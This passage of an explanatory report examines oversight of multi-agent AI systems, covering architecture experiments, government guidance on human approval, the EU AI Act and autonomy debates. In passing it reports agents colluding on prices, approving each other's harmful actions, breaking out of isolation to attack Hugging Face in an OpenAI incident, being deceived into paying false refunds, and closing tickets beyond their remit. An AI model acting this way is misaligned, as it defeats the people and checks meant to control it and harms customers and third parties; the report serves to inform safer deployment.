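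The company can still lower its agent's limit, but it has no marketplace to appeal to if the agent ignores the change. It can complain to the seller or go to court if it can identify the seller. If the seller turns out to be a fraud, the company can stop its agent from dealing with that seller, but the seller's agent can move on to another buyer.

Payment networks can supply some common rules even when agents have different owners. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. This helps to attribute the payment, but not to judge whether the seller's claims were true.

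In both places, the most dependable protection is for the company's payment system to check the current limit at the moment of payment. That check blocks the $14,000 payment whether or not anyone governs the seller. The company might still owe the money under the agreement, so its agent should also check the limit before agreeing to a price.

Reid and colleagues describe two approaches for companies that do enter open environments. A company can restrict its agent to a narrow task with few tools, which makes it safer but less useful. Or it can let a more capable agent deal with other agents that follow the same voluntary standards, using public identity registries and reputation systems. Much of that infrastructure is immature, and the agents it is supposed to check may be able to manipulate it.

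### How rare deliberate coordination still is

Most companies are not yet close to running such systems. Reid and colleagues consulted organisations in mid-2026 and found that, except in coding tools, they seldom connected their agents on purpose. The researchers had not yet seen an organisation link agents from different business functions through explicit protocols.

Customer-facing agents had narrow tasks, such as turning submitted documents into structured data or answering questions from approved sources. Companies had to protect their reputations and sometimes satisfy regulators, and their risk assessors were reluctant to approve systems whose possible actions nobody could list in advance.

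Agents that negotiate with outsiders often still deal with humans. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but people negotiate for the suppliers. The example of two agents handling a purchase of servers therefore partly describes future use.

The finding comes from conversations with a selection of industry representatives, including some from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services and startups that supply agents. The authors thank ten people for this help. The report gives no count of the organisations that had or hadn't connected their agents, and ten people can't represent industry as a whole. The authors call the result a snapshot of a rapidly changing market, and found it hard to judge how far startups had got with more autonomous agents.

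The consultation also covered businesses rather than private users. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home doesn't need a risk department's approval to connect it to other people's agents.

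## An experiment that compared five architectures on the same tasks

Few companies connect their agents on purpose, and on many tasks doing so may not help much. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from December 2025, compared single agents with four kinds of agent group on the same tasks. Averaged over all the tasks, the groups did 0.3% worse than the single agents, but the results ranged from an 81% improvement on financial research to a 70% decline on a planning game.

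*Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google Research post (Kim and Liu, 2026), describes the first version of the study, which covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. The revised version covers 260, and some of the original conclusions are now weaker. The researchers' formula for predicting how well a system will do explained 51% of the variation in the first version and 37% in the revised one.

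### The five arrangements

- **Single agent:** One agent does the whole task in one loop, with at most ten rounds.
- **Independent:** Three agents work separately and never communicate. A final step joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralised:** An orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds, checks their results and combines them. This is a delegating agent.
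- **Decentralised:** Three agents debate the task for three rounds, and each can address all the others. This is a small swarm of equals.
- **Hybrid:** An orchestrator is in charge, but the subagents can also send each other a limited number of messages. Claude Code's agent teams work in a similar way.

None of the five is a pipeline with a fixed order of stages, and no person takes part in any of them.

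### Nine models and six benchmarks

The researchers used three models each from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5). All nine were several releases old by October 2026. The researchers first tested every model in all five architectures on four benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, which made 180 configurations. Sonnet 3.7 was no longer available when they added two more benchmarks, so they tested the other eight models on those, bringing the total to 260. The published averages for the two added benchmarks also seem to include Gemini 3 Flash, which is not counted in that total.

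In the table, the changes are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Benchmark | What the agents do | Tasks | Tools | Single agent succeeds | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Answer an analyst's questions about companies | 50 | 5 | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts spread over several websites | 100 | 3 | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
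| WorkBench | Handle email, calendars and customer records | 100 | 16 | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Administer computers by typing commands | 20 | 2 | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 20 | 7 | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Make objects in the game Minecraft | 100 | 4 | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

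### How equal the budgets were

A group that uses more computation than a single agent may outperform it for that reason alone, as may have happened with Anthropic's research system. The researchers therefore gave every arrangement the same prompts and tools, and they report that each used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. When the total number of tokens is fixed, each message between agents leaves fewer for the task. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, or about 670 tokens per turn, while a hybrid group took 44.3 turns, or about 110 tokens per turn.

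Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with equal budgets. The paper states that the single agent received extra rounds to make up for working alone, but the listed settings limit it to ten, while the three subagents in a centralised group may use up to 45 between them (3 agents × 5 rounds of orchestration × 3 rounds each). The single agents also achieved 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens and the centralised groups 21.5, although both solved nearly the same share of tasks. This implies that the groups used about three times as many tokens, which conflicts with an equal budget of 4,800 unless that budget counts only some of the tokens. Yang and Shi (2026), who later tested the study's conclusions in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, also found no description of a token limit that the software enforced during each task.

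If the groups did have more computation, their losses are more convincing because they lost despite that advantage, but their gains are less certain because the extra computation may explain them.

### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

The 81% gain on Finance-Agent is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks solved. In the paper's example, a single agent searched the news, looked through company filings in limited depth, and then followed one lead after another without researching broadly enough. In a centralised group, one subagent read about regulation and news, another read the filings, and a third studied the effect on the company's operations. The subagents could work at the same time, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

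In PlanCraft, by contrast, a single agent can make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to do the crafting. The first two roles were unnecessary because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory. The group used up its budget on messages about a task that could not usefully be divided. The success rate fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 28.2% with an orchestrator and 17.0% with independent agents.

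The losses of 39% to 70% that people often quote for "sequential tasks" all come from PlanCraft, and the gains of 57% to 81% all come from Finance-Agent. A Minecraft recipe is a much simpler sequence than an insurance claim, so the size of the loss may not apply to other tasks, but the reason for it probably does. A refund is also sequential. The shop has to find the order before it can decide what to pay, so separate agents can't do those steps at the same time. Comparing offers from six suppliers would be easier to divide among agents.

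The researchers also give each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, and suggest that groups stop helping at about 0.40. But the benchmarks where groups gained the most (Finance-Agent, 0.407) and lost the most (PlanCraft, 0.419) have nearly the same score. The score also depends partly on how badly groups did on the benchmark, so a developer can't calculate it for a new task without first trying a group on it.

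### The number of tools

The paper's first version presented a conflict between tools and coordination as one of its main results. The idea is that an agent with many tools needs much of its budget to choose and use them, and coordination uses up part of that budget. The revised version says only that tool-heavy tasks "appear to" suffer from coordination.

The change is justified because each benchmark has its own number of tools, so the 260 configurations include only six different tool counts, and the benchmarks also differ in many other ways. The effect is clear in a simple analysis (p = 0.002). When the researchers allowed for the similarity between configurations on the same benchmark, p rose to 0.205, which means a pattern at least this strong would appear about one time in five even if there were no effect.

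The individual results don't show a simple pattern either. Centralised groups lost 1.2% on WorkBench, which has 16 tools, but 19.2% on Terminal-Bench, which has two. The researchers suggest that an orchestrator has too little to organise with only two tools, which would make both very few and very many tools a disadvantage.

### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known practical advice is to add agents only if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. It comes from two numbers in the researchers' formula. Adding agents has a small positive effect (0.040) and a negative one that grows with the single agent's success rate (0.236 × that rate). The formula measures the rate in standard deviations from the average, and the two effects cancel at

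0.040 ÷ 0.236 ≈ 0.17

This is slightly above the average and corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

The threshold is much less certain than a single percentage suggests, because the first number could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155. If the second is held fixed, the two effects could cancel anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The revised paper calls declining benefits the most robust finding, because the single agent's success rate remains significant under the strictest statistical check. But the effect that passed that check is that systems score higher where single agents do well. The number that measures the decline in benefits, 0.236, didn't pass (p = 0.105).

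On the two benchmarks added later, the threshold correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether a group would beat a single agent. The researchers compared the single agent with the best of the four groups, which gave the groups four chances to beat it by luck. Each case also had only 20 tasks, and at least five of the 15 correct predictions depended on a single task. For each of three newer models, the formula as a whole predicted that the hybrid arrangement would do best, but another arrangement did better.

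### Two measures of error amplification

The paper measures error amplification in two ways, only one of which compares final error rates. The often-cited claim that independent agents multiply errors by 17.2 and centralised groups by only 4.4 uses figures from the other measure.

The task-level measure does compare them:

error rate = 1 − share of tasks solved

task-level amplification = group's error rate ÷ single agent's error rate

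Overall, single agents solved 46.6% of tasks and independent groups solved 37.0%. Out of 1,000 tasks, a single agent would fail 534 and an independent group 630. The amplification is 630 ÷ 534 ≈ 1.18, which means the independent group fails 18% more often.

The trace-level measure uses the tokens in the recorded runs to estimate how much extra work the agents' coordination failures cause. It describes the course of a run rather than its result, since a group can waste a lot of work on an error and still finish with the right answer.

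| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The task-level column is derived from the overall success rates. Three of the groups are slightly below the range of about 1.1 to 1.3 that the revised paper gives for this measure.

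The figure of 17.2 can't be a ratio of final error rates, because an independent group would then fail 17.2 × 534 ≈ 9,200 tasks out of 1,000. Even a group that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1,000 ÷ 534 ≈ 1.87, which also rules out 4.4.

It isn't clear what the figure of 17.2 describes. The paper connects it to coordination failures, but also records no such failures in independent groups, whose agents have nothing to coordinate. Once the researchers controlled for the other measures, trace-level amplification had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.658).

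The figures have nevertheless spread without this context. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, a proposal for checking agents' actions before they take effect, He and Yu (2026) write that uncoordinated systems can amplify errors by up to 17 times and centralised ones by about 4.4. They also credit the numbers to the MAST study of failure types.

### What a central check adds to oversight

The smaller figures still support checking the agents' work. Groups that used an orchestrator or debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while independent groups made 4.6% more. Centralised groups were best at keeping track of information, omitting something they needed at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 11.2% for decentralised groups and 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

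But the centralised groups didn't solve more tasks overall. They probably lost on coordination what they gained from checking, since they took almost four times as many turns as a single agent. A person who reviewed every turn would also have almost four times as much to read. In the researchers' estimate, the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents:

turns ≈ 2.72 × (agents + 0.5)^1.724

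The formula gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The study tested no group larger than nine, so the formula can't be relied on for a swarm like the one at OpenAI.

An orchestrator that checks everything is also a single point of failure. If the orchestrator in the shop's refund system accepts the false claim about a £900 refund, it can order the payment without another agent reviewing the decision. The study didn't deceive or disable any orchestrators, so it can't measure how often such failures would happen or how much damage they would do.

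The experiment did vary how capable the orchestrator was. In all three model families, a weaker model directing stronger subagents did better on BrowseComp-Plus than a stronger model directing weaker ones (21% against 19% for OpenAI, 42% against 37% for Anthropic, 23% against 18% for Google). These differences are small for a test of 100 tasks. For OpenAI and Google, both mixes also scored 13 to 19 percentage points lower than a centralised group made up only of the stronger model. For Anthropic, the paper gives conflicting figures for that comparison. A company that uses a weaker orchestrator to save money may therefore get fewer tasks solved. The weaker model may also be easier to deceive, which a test of success on harmless tasks wouldn't reveal.

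The study measured whether agents completed their tasks, but it didn't measure human oversight or the misuse of tools. Nobody had to approve an action or monitor or stop a run. WorkBench comes closest to measuring misuse, because it checks whether the agents made the expected changes to email, calendars and records. But it counts sending a confidential file to the wrong person as the same failure as never sending it. A centralised group of agents can therefore score well and still be unsafe with a payment tool.

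Reid and colleagues consider the evaluation of whole multi-agent systems an open problem. The agents and the links between them can change after deployment, whereas the five-architecture experiment fixed both beforehand. The same starting point can also lead to different outcomes, so testers have to repeat each run. The cost of testing rises quickly with the number of agents.

### Customer service conversations in a 2026 test

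Yang and Shi tested the 45% threshold in October 2026 on tasks much like the shop's refunds. An AI model played customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, and the agents had to help them while following the company's rules. In the group, an orchestrator talked to the customer, only a database agent could use tools, and an adviser interpreted the rules. The researchers registered their plan beforehand and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models.

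The group did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. In ten combinations the single agent scored clearly above 45%, and the group lost, as the threshold predicts. In two the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the group should have won, but it lost by 13 and 22 points. The ten correct predictions are only weak support for the threshold, because always predicting a win for the single agent would have been right in those cases too.

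The group could use four times as many tokens as a single agent needed for a fairly long conversation, and it often ran out. Yang and Shi removed the limit in the two cases below 45%. In one, the group matched the single agent but used 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens. In the other, it still scored 10 points lower.

Unlike the original study, this one counted wrongful changes to the database, such as a booking that an agent cancels against the rules. The outcomes over the 13 combinations were:

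| Outcome | Single agent | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1,362 | 768 |
| Wrongful change to the database | 55 | 43 |
| Ran out of budget | 0 | 666 |
| Didn't make a required change | 126 | 268 |
| Other failure | 407 | 205 |
| Total | 1,950 | 1,950 |

The drop from 55 to 43 is too small to distinguish from chance. The test could have missed a moderate benefit, because under its definition wrongful changes were possible in only 564 of the 1,950 conversations. But its results give no reason to believe that splitting the work among an orchestrator, an adviser and a database agent by itself prevents unauthorised actions. Wrongful changes fell by half in only one case, from 28 to 14, and in that case 35 more conversations ran out of budget or lacked a required change.

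The group had a serious defect. Its orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and only a quarter of its orders to change something went through exactly as issued. Some orders named tools that didn't exist, others used the wrong labels for the data, and the database agent refused or diverted 41%. Yang and Shi had set a minimum of 90% for orders going through as issued. They built a correction that raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but didn't repeat the main test with it. The results therefore count against this particular group more than against delegation in general. They also depended on which model played the simulated customer, and with a different one the tied case became a 10-point win for the group.

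Other work from 2026 is also mostly unfavourable to groups when they get no extra computation. According to Yang and Shi's summary, Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and several kinds of group the same reasoning budget, and the single agent won or tied at every budget except the smallest. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that automatically designed groups mostly did worse than asking one model five times and taking the most common answer, although the groups cost up to ten times as much. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) derives theorems about error amplification and sequential tasks that agree in direction with published results, but the theorems are not new experimental evidence.

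A more specific kind of check has done better. According to Yang and Shi, Kang and colleagues added a verifier that compares an agent's actions with the conversation, and the share of airline tasks the agent solved in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points.

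## What governments advise, and the dispute over human approval

The comparisons of agent groups involved no human approval, so they can't show when a person should have to approve an agent's actions. Several governments have published advice on this. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, is for any organisation that deploys agents. Six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* are for civil servants.

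| | Who approves | Limits on tools | Several agents | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A person, at checkpoints the organisation defines, such as payments and deletions | Minimum access, enforced by software rather than prompts where possible | Describes sequential, supervisor and swarm systems and their risks | No |
| Five Eyes | Several agents for moderate stakes, and a person as well for high stakes | Minimum access, checked at every request | Separate roles, and delegation that expires and leaves a record | No |
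| Canada | A person, before most actions that send, spend or change records | Read-only by default where possible | A named person answers for subagents too | No, but a separate directive may apply |
| Australia | A person, before sensitive actions such as payments | Approved tools with minimum access | A supervisor agent, and a person accountable for the whole system's results | Agencies are "expected to apply" it |

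Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The Five Eyes agencies describe their text as general guidance and accept no liability for it. A Canadian department has to check whether its agent falls under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is mandatory. Australia's addendum is harder to classify because it is presented as best practice guidance, yet its criteria on monitoring begin with what agencies "must" do.

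### When a person has to approve

The Government of Canada illustrates growing autonomy with an agent that schedules meetings. At level 1, the agent suggests times, and a person chooses one and sends the invitations. At level 2, it drafts an invitation for approval. At level 3, a user tells it to arrange a meeting with Marc, Lisa and Darren next week, and it does so, logs its actions and notifies the user. At level 4, it also monitors people's availability, proposes or makes changes within set limits, and refers exceptions to a person.

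The guide requires confirmation before an action that changes a system's state, unless the impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. An invitation to three colleagues probably meets both conditions, so a level 3 agent could send it without confirmation. A £40 refund might meet the first but not the second, because the shop can't simply take the money back.

Singapore's framework uses similar criteria and includes an example from Dayos, a company that automates office software. Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts once the user has confirmed its proposal, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix for an engineer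 to approve. It may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The first group also includes requests for access, which Dayos considers fully reversible, although withdrawing access doesn't retrieve files that someone has already copied.

The Five Eyes agencies are more cautious and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They still give rules for higher-stakes tasks, presumably because a harmless task can turn into a harmful one. In one of their scenarios, a malicious employee asks an agent to install security patches and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete logs.

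They want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. For actions with moderate stakes, they recommend approval by several agents. That is weak protection if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, or approve each other's harmful actions as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency allows oversight before, during or after an action. One of its example agents is a supervisor, which monitors the work, pauses it for required approvals, and triggers a rollback or shutdown when the system crosses a threshold. In Singapore's framework, by contrast, a supervisor is an agent that delegates work to specialists and coordinates them.

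If Australia's supervisor agent overlooks a payment that needs approval, the official may never receive the request. The addendum also mentions workflow software that handles approvals. An agency could have that software hold every payment for approval, whatever the supervisor agent concludes.

### Checking the people who approve

IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale, and recommends auditing the human reviewers as well as the agents. An organisation can measure how often reviewers reject or change a proposed action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve without reading, but it may also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. To tell which, the organisation needs to know how many bad proposed actions the reviewers received.

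Approval requests also have to be understandable. The framework describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which explains complex commands in plain language before a developer approves them. This addresses Timothy Lee's complaint that he often didn't know what Claude Code was about to do. But if the agent writes the explanation and has been deceived, it might describe a harmful command as harmless.

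The Government of Canada warns that people who leave decisions to agents may lose the skill to notice errors. It suggests that experts occasionally do the agent's work by hand and compare the results. It also advises departments to plan how much oversight they need, who will provide it, and how to deal with reviewers' fatigue.

### Limits on tools

Singapore's regulator advises making a tool unavailable rather than telling the model not to use it. It gives similar advice for OpenClaw, the personal agent many Moltbook users ran, because a model may stop following a rule in its prompt. It also advises against one all-powerful agent and against installing OpenClaw on a device that holds sensitive data.

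Removing a tool may not be enough, as one of Canada's illustrative cases shows. An agent is supposed only to draft replies to service requests, but during a busy period it begins to trigger closures, because the ticket system automatically closes a request after certain replies or transfers. Some clients get incomplete help as a result. The agent can close requests even though nobody meant to let it. The department's safeguards are a draft-only mode and an automatic pause if the agent triggers a closure anyway.

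The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want software to check permissions at every request. In another of their scenarios, a customer service agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at startup. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, uses it to reach account functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Separating those agents from the rest of the system would make them harder to reach.

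### What the advice adds for several agents

IMDA lists three ways agents can fail together, and testing each agent alone can miss all of them. Agents may interpret the same request differently. They may pursue conflicting goals, as when one agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and another blocks refunds above a threshold. They may also collude without being told to. For example, pricing agents from competing firms might observe each other's prices and both settle on higher ones.

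The texts differ on who answers for a subagent. Singapore's framework lets an organisation tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Canada's guide requires a designated human owner, whose responsibility extends to subagents. When the owner leaves, the department must pause, reassign or deactivate the agents unless someone else takes them over. Canada's rule is better for a long chain of agents, because under Singapore's an investigator could trace a wrong payment to a supervising agent and still have to find the person responsible.

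The Five Eyes agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own permissions. They would also prohibit unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a record of who passed authority to whom. Singapore recommends that authority be non-transferable by default, so a lead agent couldn't just hand its credential to a subagent.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires that each agent and the whole system be monitored, including for conflicts between the agents' goals. It also wants a person to be accountable for the results, even in a complex multi-agent system.

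None of this advice sets a separate approval threshold for swarms. Whether a person must approve an action depends mainly on what it would do, so a payment needs the same approval whether one agent or 20 prepared it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. The shop's refund agent and the household insurer's pipeline would probably not count as high-risk. The oversight rules are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026.

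Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit its risks, its autonomy and the context. They must enable the person in charge to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
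- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The organisation that uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action. Its strictest rule concerns systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

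These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. ServisBOT, a company that sells customer service software, reports that an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, they apply from 2 August 2028.

The European Commission applies the ordinary rules for AI systems and models to agents, rather than treating them as a separate category. This leaves unclear where a system of many agents begins and ends. For example, a recruiter's lead agent might ask another company's agent to assess an applicant's qualifications. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a way to interrupt the high-risk system, but it doesn't specify whether that system includes the other company's agent. If it does, the recruiter may have no way to stop that agent. The problem is greatest in open environments, where no common authority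 governs the agents.

A second uncertainty concerns systems that change after release. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds it unclear where behaviour the provider anticipated ends and a substantial modification, which can trigger a new assessment, begins. It concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently comply with the Act. It advises providers to start by listing everything their agents can do to the outside world. For an agent that delegates, that list would have to include whatever its subagents can do.

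It's also unclear what evidence of oversight a company needs. *Article 14 at runtime*, a discussion on a Commission forum, argues for evidence about each action rather than each model. A log could then show that somebody was able to stop the rejection of a particular job applicant. A technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight may eventually help, but it was still in development when Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), revised its guidelines.

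Some EU rules do mention groups of agents. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren points to the voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, which lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies developers should evaluate. Following the code can make a model less likely to collude, but it doesn't give a recruiter using the agents a stop button.

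### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers think advice and stop buttons aren't enough, and that companies shouldn't build the most autonomous agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as users hand over control. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it selects tools; and at the fourth, it decides how long to continue. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, which could override the limits people have set.

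The paper examines how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. It finds that some benefits, such as assistance and efficiency, also grow with autonomy, but it identifies no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. Its conclusion is based on product descriptions, news reports and earlier research, not on a count of harms at each level of autonomy. It also describes a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

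For a single agent, the argument is convincing when nothing limits what the agent's code can reach. But whether an agent writes code is a poor test of whether people control it. Claude Code routinely writes and runs new code, and a developer can still approve each command or confine it to an isolated machine. The paper's definition allows for this, since it covers only code "beyond predefined constraints", although its table of levels omits that condition. An agent that uses only a fixed payment tool never reaches the highest level, even if it makes payments all day without approval.

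In a chain of agents, one might write a script and another run it. Neither does both, so a company that assessed them separately could miss that together they form a fully autonomous system. The paper mentions multi-agent systems only briefly, but its argument should apply to the whole chain.

In the case of swarms, OpenAI's July incident supports the argument. The agents attacked Hugging Face, where the paper's four authors worked when they wrote it. The 1980 case also suggests that a person needs a second source of information to intervene. The staff had one, but someone who reads only a swarm's own messages doesn't.

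### Supervising agents like employees

The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2024, with several colleagues, that competition might force companies and governments to cut back on human checks of AI decisions. In his Understanding AI essay, Lee considers the choice between staying competitive and keeping those checks a false one. He argues that people have always delegated work to others whose goals might differ from theirs, and that they limit the risk by restricting access and reviewing results. He expects some organisations to supervise their agents badly, as some do with employees.

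He thinks the approach works outside software too. Executives write memos about how they will make and sell a product before they launch it, and engineers draw up detailed factory plans that others can examine before construction starts. An agent could prepare such documents, and people could review them before anything irreversible happens. The amount of review can vary with the stakes. A hospital might test a software update for months, while a small video game company might skip formal review.

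This argument is strong when a single agent has a narrow task and produces a result that someone can inspect. It's weaker when an agent answers customers all day, because each reply takes effect immediately and there is no finished plan to review.

Companies also have long experience of separating employees' duties so that the person who requests a payment can't approve it, and they can separate agents' credentials in the same way. But an employee in the payments department might ask why a customer should get £900 for a £40 kettle. A payment subagent may just follow the lead agent's instruction, so the shop needs software or a person to check the amount.

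Lee's comparison is much less convincing for a swarm. He recommends a separate sandbox for each copy of an agent, which is roughly what OpenAI intended in July. The failure of that isolation doesn't refute him, since better isolation might have worked. But his methods depend on the supervisor knowing which agents work together, and OpenAI's staff didn't know. When the agents have different owners, no single employer can supervise them all.

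### Whether constant approval can be staffed

At an event in Washington on 21 October, two American officials disagreed about how involved humans should be in agents' work, according to MeriTalk (2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, who leads a security team at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited support from contractors. He would rather have the tools do the work and report back, with continuous monitoring and restricted permissions, and he wouldn't give an agent the same access rights he has.

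Bengio and Hinton expected competition to reduce human checks, but Rojas's point shows that tight budgets can reduce them too. The two officials may disagree less than it seems, because "in the loop" can mean approving every step or only the important ones.

These two policies require very different amounts of staff time for approvals. In the experiment with five architectures, a single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, and groups with three working agents averaged about 26 to 28 under the two arrangements below. Suppose an agency handles 1,000 such tasks a day, each task ends in one payment, and an approval takes 30 seconds.

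| Arrangement | Approving every turn | Approving only the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60 hours | 8 hours |
| Lead agent with three subagents | 231 hours | 8 hours |
| Three equal agents | 218 hours | 8 hours |

Approving every turn would take seven or eight people working eight-hour days for the single agent, and 27 to 29 for the groups. If only payments needed approval, one person would be enough. Rojas is therefore right about constant approval, and adding agents makes the problem worse. Phogat's rule is practical if it covers only actions with serious consequences, which is close to what the official guides recommend.

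However, 30 seconds may be too little for a payment that several agents prepared. If the clerk needs five minutes to find out where the amount came from, checking 1,000 payments takes 83 hours, or about one working day for ten people. A chain of agents could shorten this by passing on the customer's original request and the price from the shop's records. The amount is harder to trace when equal agents settle it in a long exchange of messages.

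Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet, which sells security products, told the same audience to divide tasks among agents, give each only the permissions it needs, and place controls outside the model. He also wanted the employees responsible for an agent to have a kill switch. A kill switch can reasonably replace constant approval for a single agent if its mistakes are reversible. In a chain of agents, it also has to stop the subagents.

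A swarm can also act through routes that nobody has thought to guard, as OpenAI's did, and the person who approves its actions then gets no chance to refuse. Limits on what the agents can reach therefore have to come before human approval.
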